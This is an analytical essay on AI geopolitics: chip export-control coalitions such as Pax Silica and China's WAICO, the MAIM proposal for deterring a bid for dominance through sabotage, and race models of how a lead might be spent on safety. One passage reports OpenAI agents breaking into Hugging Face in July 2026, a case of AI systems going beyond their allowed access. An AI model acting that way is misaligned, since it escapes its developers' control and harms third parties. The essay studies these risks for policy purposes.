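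Members of a coalition against China have more trade to lose than CoCom's members did, which makes the coalition harder to hold together. CoCom's members sold little to the Soviet bloc, while ASML sold about €10 billion worth of goods and services to China in 2024, more than a third of its total sales. China can also retaliate. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. European carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order within weeks.

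CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and needs consensus to change its lists. It is therefore of little use for a ban on AI chips, and the United States has had to build a new coalition.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, although Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts both as founders. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the declaration as non-binding.

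The group then grew quickly. India joined in February 2026. In June the Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission joined, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports, and the Commission signed on behalf of the EU. By August ITIF counted 25 signatories. Pax Silica also includes Qatar and the UAE, which are not democracies. Their money and energy for data centers seem to have mattered more than their form of government.

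Ten participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, on November 15, 2026. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The State Department's text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, calls the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared endeavor. The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five:

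- policy frameworks that favor innovation
- adoption of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The Declaration does much less than CoCom did. CoCom's members had common lists and could veto each other's exceptions. The San Francisco signatories affirm their shared principles and promise to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government with its own list and licensing. The State Department's announcement mentions no inspections or penalties. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed, so the group lacks the governments that oversee ASML and TSMC. Both already restrict some sales to China, so they may cooperate anyway.

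Pax Silica has also produced few concrete results. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists complaints that it is unfocused, centers on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best option available, partly because Washington can make a separate deal with each partner based on what that partner does well. The project most relevant to export controls is Pax Pass, a pilot scheme in Panama to speed up customs for trusted shippers. It would verify and track cargo, and Bean thinks the data could help governments enforce controls on chips. A tracking system might have exposed the unmarked boxes in the Supermicro case, if the ports the smugglers shipped through had used it.

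Pax Silica does not appear to require its members to make AI safe, so a government could comply with everything it asks and still let its companies release untested models. None of the five proposed groups is about testing models or keeping control of them, though the last could take up the protection of model weights. The separate statement on AI that 35 countries signed in June commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulations. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

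### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built a larger group with much less advanced technology. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Eight more signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On November 6, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). By November 9, its foreign ministry was referring to 38 founding members.

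Any state may join WAICO. A council will make its decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's priorities as building up poorer countries' AI skills, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the United Nations. It also repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The share of population is closer to 40%, and China accounts for over two-fifths of that. Most other members have little AI industry.

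| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal form** | Non-binding declarations, plus separate deals with Washington | An international agreement that members ratify |
| **Who may join** | Partners that Washington accepts | Any state |
| **What it can withhold** | Advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines | Very little, since anyone can download China's open-weight models |
| **Main offer** | Investment, access to compute, a place in the supply chain | Training, cheap models, help putting AI to use |
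| **Position on safety** | Prefers light regulation | Names safe AI as an aim, but not as one of its three priorities |

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the launch to argue that a handful of countries or companies must not govern AI. European researchers are more wary. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 says that Beijing wants to make state control of information a normal part of AI governance, and that Serbia's membership should be a wake-up call for Europe. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks WAICO so far mostly brings together things China was already doing with individual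 countries, but says it could make AI safer if it led Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on June 25, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. ANKASAM's *From Critical Minerals to Artificial Intelligence* describes this as part of Kazakhstan's policy of having many economic partners. Kazakhstan may be the only country in both groups, but others deal with both sides. Indonesia helped found WAICO and, according to Bean, is meant to be part of the second phase of Pax Pass. India belongs to Pax Silica and to BRICS, one of the groups with which China promises to set up AI cooperation centers.

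For Washington, members like Kazakhstan are useful but risky. Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need, and better relations with the United States may keep it from depending entirely on China. But it is also in a customs union with Russia, so a chip that enters Kazakhstan legally can cross into Russia without an ordinary customs check. A coalition that admits such countries needs to monitor chips after they arrive, but Pax Silica leaves that to each member.

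### What members get

A country that gives up sales to China will want something in return. The June statement promises to expand access to compute and data centers, help venture capital cross borders, and explore joint exports of AI systems, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). China's offer is smaller but easier to use. Xi pledged 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. Chinese companies' open-weight models are also already cheap or free. A health ministry that wants a model to translate medical advice may not need an American one that scores better at advanced mathematics.

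China may not keep offering its models on such easy terms. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection that companies can't charge much for models that anyone may run, and that Chinese developers are making almost no visible profit. If Beijing had to pay for the next generation of models itself, it might start to attach conditions.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", published in 2024, proposes a more demanding bargain. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating their own frontier AI so that it doesn't endanger the world, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and using measures such as export controls to keep non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Countries outside the coalition would get access to AI if they accepted its rules, and members would accept those rules first. This is a much better design for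 safety than Pax Silica, because members would have to regulate their own AI to get the chips.

The coalition depends on promises that may be hard to keep. Allies have to give up sales now, while most of the benefits of powerful AI would come later, when a leader with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't need its allies any more. The leader could make its promise to share those benefits more credible by handing over something valuable early, such as chips in the partners' own data centers, but it couldn't easily take them back. Atoms for Peace, the American program that O'Keefe's title refers to, ran into a similar problem. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes and the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

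Partners might dislike access over the internet because the leader could withdraw it more easily. Financial Express reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to restrict foreigners' access. Blablová thinks episodes like this make China look like the steadier partner. To win over outsiders, a coalition would probably do better to guarantee continued access, and publish the grounds for ending it, than to issue another declaration.

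### Costs to allies and a counter-bloc

Critics say that excluding China drives it to form its own bloc. China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by rejecting "exclusive groupings", according to Tseng, a reporter for The Epoch Times, which is very hostile to the Chinese government. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese institute contrasts WAICO's open membership with an American approach of export controls and technology blocs.

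China's premier proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed, and the organization builds on a Chinese governance initiative of 2023, so it didn't begin as a response to Pax Silica. Beijing would probably have wanted its own institution anyway. But American chip controls began in October 2022, so they may have made the idea more urgent, and they certainly give China a good argument when it recruits members. So far WAICO has done the United States little harm, because its members can't supply the chips that China lacks. It could do more harm later if they bought Huawei's chips in large numbers or hosted Chinese data centers.

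Allies have stronger grounds for complaint about costs. On the day that Singapore and Israel joined the coalition by signing the San Francisco Declaration, BIS announced its remote-access rule, which burdens chip buyers in Singapore and chip designers in Israel. American pressure on allies has backfired before. In 1982 President Reagan used sanctions to try to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, told them to honor their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months.

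Europe could in principle use ASML to bargain for better terms. The Elcano Royal Institute thinks the EU's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its position. The Netherlands controls ASML's machines but faces American pressure and Chinese retaliation largely alone.

The most serious objection to using the entente strategy to buy time is that the members of a coalition built for dominance may not care about safety. Governments join Pax Silica for investment and market access, so they would oppose a pause. If Washington proposed to stop training for six months, data centers in Qatar and the UAE would sit partly idle, and South Korea would lose orders for memory. Each new member that profits from the growth of AI makes the coalition better at denying China chips and probably worse at slowing its own AI development. Adding a safety duty to the membership rules would be easier now than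 after members have built their data centers.

### Middle powers without a superpower

In 2025, a group that included the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed that middle powers pool their money, researchers and compute to build advanced AI, so that they wouldn't depend on the United States or China. This could give them a safer AI model and more say in how others build theirs. Unless the project agreed not to compete at the frontier, it would also add another competitor, which can make a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI races.

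Alex Amadori and colleagues (2025) propose that middle powers try to prevent superintelligence instead of building it. Countries would agree not to develop it and would put economic pressure on those that continued, starting with export controls. The pressure would increase as more countries joined, until the superpowers found it better to join too.

The suppliers would have real power in such a group. If South Korea cut off high-bandwidth memory, American chip designers would suffer within months, once their stocks ran out. A Dutch ban on exporting EUV machines would take longer to matter. But the United States helps to defend South Korea and supplies parts for ASML's machines. It could retaliate far more painfully than it did against Toshiba, so neither government is likely to cut off supplies unless its voters become much more frightened of AI than of losing American protection.

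Testing is a more realistic place to start. In 2024 ten governments, including those of Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom, formed an international network of AI safety institutes. Canada is outside Pax Silica and Kenya is a founding member of WAICO, so the network already spans the two groups. The British institute has tested both Chinese and American models. South Korea and Japan could also ask Washington to add outside testing of frontier models to the agenda of the working group on security and resilience. They would lose far less this way than through an embargo, and Washington has good reason to listen to the countries that supply its memory chips and chipmaking machines.

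## Threatening or carrying out sabotage

If export controls and alliances don't slow a rival enough, a government could damage the rival's AI projects directly, or threaten to and hope the threat works. Most of the debate about this option is about mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

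Their proposal poses a problem for the entente strategy. They expect states to sabotage any country that bids for dominance, and a coalition that openly seeks a lead of 12 to 24 months would be an obvious target.

### How MAIM would work

The argument is that other countries are unlikely to wait until a rival's superintelligence is ready before acting, because it would endanger them whether its owner used it against them or lost control of it.

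The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the paper's critics, defines this as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to the AI-assisted research companies already do.

A state that saw a recursion coming would escalate gradually. It would begin with espionage, which it needs anyway to know what its rival is doing, then move to covert sabotage and then to open cyberattacks. It would physically strike data centers only if these failed, and attacks on targets unrelated to AI would be a further escalation. Starting with small measures gives the other side several chances to back down.

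The threat could work because large AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier developers keep billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centers that are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and that most laboratories have lax security. If the United States and China can each wreck the other's bid for dominance, neither gains much by starting one, though both could still develop AI that the other finds less threatening. To maintain this deterrence, governments would discuss their red lines, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their data centers so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing a bid for dominance.

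Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to answer the objection that a victim might not know who had attacked it. They argue that the fear of sabotage can discourage a developer whoever the saboteur is, so MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. But the escalation ladder does depend on it, because a training run that fails for no visible reason looks like an ordinary fault, and Washington wouldn't learn from it that it had crossed a line set by Beijing. Rendall and colleagues also warn that after a hidden attack, a country may enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems are compromised, and so overrate its own strength.

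### A line both sides recognize

David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants an international halt to frontier AI. He took a checklist of seven conditions from the literature on deterrence and applied it to the proposal in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Apart from the general assumption that leaders respond to costs and benefits, the conditions come down to four:

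1. Both sides recognize the line, and nobody can reach the dangerous capability without crossing it.
2. The state making the threat can detect a crossing in time to act.
3. Its attack would delay the project long enough to matter.
4. The other side believes that it would go ahead.

The line is hard to draw because AI takes over research gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do. If Zhipu builds its "fully self-training" model, it isn't obvious at what point the United States would be entitled to act. A state can take advantage of this by advancing in steps too small to go to war over. A company can also get closer to automated research without aiming at it, since a model that programs better will usually also be better at building AI. A line that covered every relevant advance would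 therefore cover a lot of ordinary commercial work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested this by taking down the US power grid. This is a fair point, but everyone would notice a national blackout. Nothing so visible happens when a company raises the automated share of its research from 70% to 80%, and its own managers may disagree about the figure.

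### Detecting a dash in time

Even with an agreed line, the threat fails if a country can get from the line to safety before anyone stops it. MIRI calls this the breakout problem. Sabotage can prevent a secret dash only if

*detection time* + *decision time* + *attack time* < *dash time*

Suppose a recursion takes 12 months to produce a system powerful enough to protect its owner from any attack. Foreign spies need four months to notice it, their government needs two months to check the evidence and decide, and the attack takes one month. The attack is finished after seven months, five months before the system is ready. If the recursion takes only four months, the attack finishes three months too late.

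Much of the disagreement is about the last term. Abecassis thinks a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. But that range includes both the four-month and 12-month cases, which have opposite results.

A state could gain time by drawing the line earlier. Suppose a country has to assemble a very large cluster of chips eight months before it can begin a recursion. If assembling the cluster crosses the line, a four-month recursion becomes a 12-month dash and the five-month margin returns. MIRI prefers to draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, because outsiders can watch factories and buildings more easily than algorithms. But large clusters also run useful services, so an earlier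 line would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that if progress were slow enough, the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, and its rivals would have no reason to attack. MAIM therefore applies only when progress is fast enough to threaten rivals but slow enough for them to interrupt it.

Automated research probably makes detection harder. Much of what a foreign intelligence service knows about a laboratory comes from people who talk, change jobs or can be recruited, and an automated project needs fewer people. From outside, a data center that runs thousands of AI researchers looks much like one that serves paying customers. Automation also shortens the dash, so the attacker has less time to detect a project that is harder to spot. AI may also help spies sort through intercepted material, but they would first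 have to get inside the laboratory. Two of Rendall's co-authors argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better AI surveillance may instead protect the target, because guards could use it to catch saboteurs.

Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections, which would make detection much easier. MIRI considers this circular, since a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. That could work, but only if spies can detect the most dangerous projects before rivals first agree to inspections.

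A government also has to believe what its spies report. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Even if Chinese intelligence described an American recursion accurately, China's leaders might mistake it for an ordinary product launch.

### How long sabotage delays a project

An attacker would have to destroy a large share of a country's chips to gain much time. If the compute used for frontier training grows fivefold a year, a country that loses half its compute is back where it was about five months earlier (ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years). To set it back a full year, the attacker would have to destroy 80%. Unless the attacker also stopped deliveries of new chips, the country might recover even faster, because factories would keep supplying them at the current rate.

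China would find this much harder than the United States would. By estimates for the end of 2025, destroying 500,000 H100-equivalents would eliminate about a quarter of China's compute but less than 3% of the rest of the world's. A few very large clusters matter more than national totals suggest, so a well-chosen attack could do more damage than these percentages. Delaney adds that an attacker could make a government distrust its own model by tampering with it, or even by falsely claiming to have done so. A defense ministry would hesitate to put a model it distrusted in charge of weapons.

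Attacks on software may harm the victim less than attacks on hardware. MIRI points out that developers watch training runs closely and can return to a copy saved before the damage. In exercises about superintelligence that Abecassis observed, people playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other. Both sides continued more slowly, but he had not yet seen sabotage stop the work altogether.

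Repeated attacks can delay a project for a long time without ever ending it. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work, and a saboteur destroys three months' worth of progress every seven months. The project has four months' worth of progress after the first attack, at seven months, and eight after the second, at 14 months. It finishes in month 18, six months late. To prevent the project from ever finishing, the saboteur would have to destroy seven months' worth of progress each time.

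The best-known historical attacks were on nuclear programs.

| Target | Damage | Estimated delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork heavy-water plant, Norway, 1943–44 | Commandos destroyed about 500 kg of heavy water and the equipment that made it; bombing and the sinking of a ferry followed | A few months from the first raid | Germany repaired the plant, then abandoned production there |
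| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating | No agreed figure | Iraq started a secret weapons program |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–10 | The Stuxnet computer worm broke about 1,000 centrifuges | From almost nothing to two years | Iran replaced the machines |
| Iranian enrichment sites, June 2025 | American bombers hit three sites | From a few months to two years | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors |

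The Norwegian raids may not have delayed a German bomb at all, though they are remembered as a triumph. Germany wanted the heavy water for an experimental reactor. Its leaders had already decided in 1942 that they couldn't build a bomb in time for the war and had cut the project back. Losing the heavy water probably helped keep the reactor from ever working. An attempt in November 1942 killed 41 British soldiers and airmen without reaching the plant, and the sinking of the ferry in 1944 killed 18 people, most of them Norwegian.

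Osirak is the most worrying case. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that before the attack Iraq was drifting toward a nuclear capability without a proper weapons program. The attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but it also persuaded Saddam Hussein to begin a covert weapons program in earnest. Khidhir Hamza, who worked on the program, later said that its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, though he is not always a reliable witness. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. French technicians and international inspectors had been able to visit Osirak but had no such access to the program that replaced it.

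The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer worm, to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. Estimates of how much it delayed Iran's nuclear program disagree, even though inspectors were counting the centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that US government estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the worm had little effect, since Iran's production of enriched uranium kept rising. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

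Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Months after a strike, governments still disagreed about how long it had delayed the program, and inspectors could see less of the program than before. An attacker that hoped to use such a delay for safety work wouldn't know how much time it had.

None of these targets had nuclear weapons. Germany was already at war with the attackers, Iraq was busy fighting Iran, and Iran had limited means of hitting back at the United States. The attackers could therefore risk a failure or try again. Attacking a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a country that could destroy the attacker's cities. The nuclear programs also depended on a few specialized sites, while AI developers can move work between data centers and copy a model in hours. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz,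 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of these comparisons point to differences such as AI's many civilian uses, the role of private companies, and the difficulty of detecting something digital. Hatz thinks nuclear history can still be useful as a source of warnings. Osirak may be a better guide to how a victim would react than to how well an attack would work.

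### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American think tank RAND, argue that the threat isn't credible. Mazarr repeats their main reasons in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without using nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. They also fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" if both governments did take the threat seriously, because each would watch the other for signs of a dash and could easily misunderstand what it saw.

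Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival threatened with sabotage could deter it. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war.

How much risk they would accept depends on how well the attack would work. If they think domination would be half as bad as nuclear war, an attack that lowers the chance of domination by 30 percentage points is worth up to a 15% risk of nuclear war. An attack that only delays the Americans and lowers the chance by five points is worth at most a 2.5% risk. A threat to attack is therefore less credible when the attack would achieve only a short delay.

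Hendrycks and Khoja think that many of these complaints are really about superintelligence. Bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make governments nervous even if no one had proposed MAIM, and in their view red lines, inspections and a ladder of smaller responses would make the situation less dangerous. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", since they regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defense. Their first answer is stronger, because governments may well threaten sabotage anyway and it would be better if they discussed it beforehand. The second is weaker because few governments now regard training a model as an act of war, and a state that bombed a data center would have a hard time persuading even its own allies that it had acted in self-defense.

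The RAND researchers also object that a state loses its program whether it gives the program up or has it destroyed, so it might as well race and hope to get away with it. This overstates what the state loses by stopping. A country that stops short of a recursion keeps its data centers, can go on selling the AI it already has, and avoids further escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on defenses, which would leave it less for research and reveal its intentions. This would slow the racer down, but its rivals could then stop the protected project only with heavier weapons.

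Delaney estimates the odds of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will act and delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI by six months or more. But his second step already includes a six-month delay, so by his figures the chance of one is at least 42% (0.7 × 0.6). The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The other 17% is the chance that China causes the delay but the United States keeps going, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a larger war.

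An accident could also start the escalation. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have taken it for the first stage of a deliberate campaign. To show otherwise, OpenAI would have had to prove that it had lost control of its own systems, which would hardly have reassured a rival already worried about such a loss of control.

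### Staying vulnerable or building defenses

Under MAIM, governments would have to leave their most valuable projects open to attack. Two other MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Delaney suggests to supporters of MAIM that laboratories shouldn't aim for the highest security level, and that companies should build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

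This conflicts with a coalition's need to protect its model weights from the best foreign spies. A reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by one of the paper's authors, treats theft as a kind of sabotage because it reduces the gap between the two countries. That is true, but theft also leaves two countries with the dangerous model instead of one.

Some of the RAND critics have since proposed the opposite approach. In early 2026 Mazarr suggested that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its own. He thinks nuclear peace rested on each side's confidence that it could survive a first strike and retaliate, and that MAIM gets this backward by making first strikes part of the system. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting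 Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

Mazarr's proposal relies on his view that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, in some fields long before others, so that no single moment will give one country total superiority. If he is right, there is little reason for a preventive attack, and his plan is much safer than MAIM. If he is wrong, hidden and hardened data centers would be ideal for secretly racing to superintelligence. They would also make it harder for inspectors to verify an agreement. His plan might prevent a war over AI, but it wouldn't slow anyone down or give them more time to make AI safe, since he wants the United States to keep investing to avoid falling behind.

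Even if governments adopted MAIM, its milder options could also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only missile strikes could deter them, a situation it calls "dangerously unstable". A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another nuclear power.

### Keeping a lead or stopping everyone

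A coalition might use sabotage to hold back China while its own companies carried on, or use the threat of sabotage to enforce a limit that it also accepted for itself. Even if the attacks were the same in both cases, the other side would have very different reasons to tolerate them.

China would have no reason to accept sabotage that only protected an American lead. It would probably retaliate, and if each side set the other back by six months, the lead would not change. Both countries would reach dangerous AI six months later, which would leave more time for safety work, though researchers whose systems were under attack might not get much of it done. China would also have good reason to hide its best projects, as Iraq did after Osirak, and the coalition would then know less about the size of its lead.

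Under a mutual limit, each side gets something in return. Delaney expects that the United States would be more willing to give way if China also held back its own AI, and that China would probably agree to hold back if it were frightened enough to attack. The same reasoning should apply to a coalition that makes demands of China.

The idea of using force to stop everyone is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In his plan, force would back an agreement that many countries had already made, whereas under MAIM two rivals could start making threats without an agreement and hope to reach one later.

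In Barnett and Scher's judgment, the risk of war is high both in a world held in check by threats of sabotage and under an American national project aimed at dominance. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as medium under threats of sabotage and high under the national project. They favor an agreed halt and, unsurprisingly, rated both risks as low under one. If they are right about the first two scenarios, a coalition that sabotages its rival while racing ahead would combine the dangers of both, because it would invite retaliation while its own AI advanced quickly.

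## Spending the lead on safety

A leader can spend its lead by developing AI more slowly, or by moving people and chips from capability research to safety research, while its rival catches up.

### How long a lead lasts

A simple formula, with hypothetical speeds, gives a rough idea of how much time this buys. Suppose the lead is *L* months, the leader works at a fraction *f* of full speed and the rival at a fraction *g*. The gap shrinks by *g* − *f* months every month, so the lead runs out after

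*t* = *L* / (*g* − *f*) months

By then the leader is *t* × (1 − *f*) months behind where it would have been at full speed. This delay is the extra time for safety work.

If a leader with a six-month lead slows to half speed while its rival continues at full speed, the lead lasts 12 months and the leader's progress is delayed by six. If obstruction holds the rival to 80% of full speed, the lead lasts 20 months and the delay is ten.

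| Leader's speed | Rival at full speed | Rival at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Lead lasts 6 months; delay of 6 | Lead lasts 7.5 months; delay of 7.5 |
| 50% | 12 months; delay of 6 | 20 months; delay of 10 |
| 70% | 20 months; delay of 6 | 60 months; delay of 18 |

Against a rival at full speed, the delay equals the original lead, however gently the leader slows down. Slowing gently gains much more time than stopping if the rival is obstructed, but the 60 months in the table are optimistic because export controls would probably weaken over five years. All these figures assume that the leader uses up its whole lead. If it kept two months in reserve, the 12 months in the first example would fall to eight and the delay to four.

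The formula ignores copying, which makes the rival's speed depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls the benefit of following closely "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind others. Drafting includes distillation and waiting for training data to get cheaper. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. If half of China's speed depended on following American work, an American slowdown to half speed would reduce China's speed to 75%. A six-month lead would then last 24 months, and American development would be delayed by 12 months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimates of drafting rest on little evidence.

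The lead could run out sooner if AI speeds up the rival's research. If the rival's AI systems doubled its research speed after six months while the leader stayed at half speed, the lead would last eight months instead of 12, and the delay would be only four months.

The leading American AI company is less far ahead of its American rivals than of its Chinese ones. Amodei says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If one company slows down alone, an American competitor will therefore overtake it long before a Chinese one does, and the most advanced AI will arrive almost as soon as it would have anyway. The United States can use its lead over China for safety only if all its leading companies slow down together.

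### What race models predict

The entente strategy assumes that a leader with a longer lead will be more careful. The race model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* supports this under certain assumptions. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI causes no disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0. At *e* = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success.

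With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader's safest choice follows from what would tempt the other team to cut corners. Let Δ be the gap in capability and *s* the leader's safety level. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. This is worth doing if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety level only to

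*s* = Δ / *e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*)

If *e* is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. A gap of 0.3 cuts that chance to 40%, and a gap of 0.5 cuts it to zero.

Under the same formula, obstructing rivals could backfire. If export controls widened the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. In this model, widening the gap makes AI safer only if enmity rises by a smaller percentage than the gap does.

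In the model, teams also run greater risks when they know more about each other. Take two teams with full enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both, the average gap between their capabilities is a third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. A leader that discovers it is far ahead can take more precautions, but close races are more common in the model, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to take fewer. Measuring the American lead more accurately could therefore make the leader more or less careful, depending on how large the lead turns out to be.

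These results depend on the assumption that only the first AI matters. A careless follower might finish second and still cause a disaster. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A cautious leader would have to stop such projects or defend against the AIs they build, and the model includes neither task.

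A larger lead may also make the follower more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioral experiment in which participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponents' choices in earlier rounds, so caution could spread in the same way as recklessness. People playing a game may not behave like governments or companies, but the result is a reason to consider how a lead affects the follower as well as the leader.

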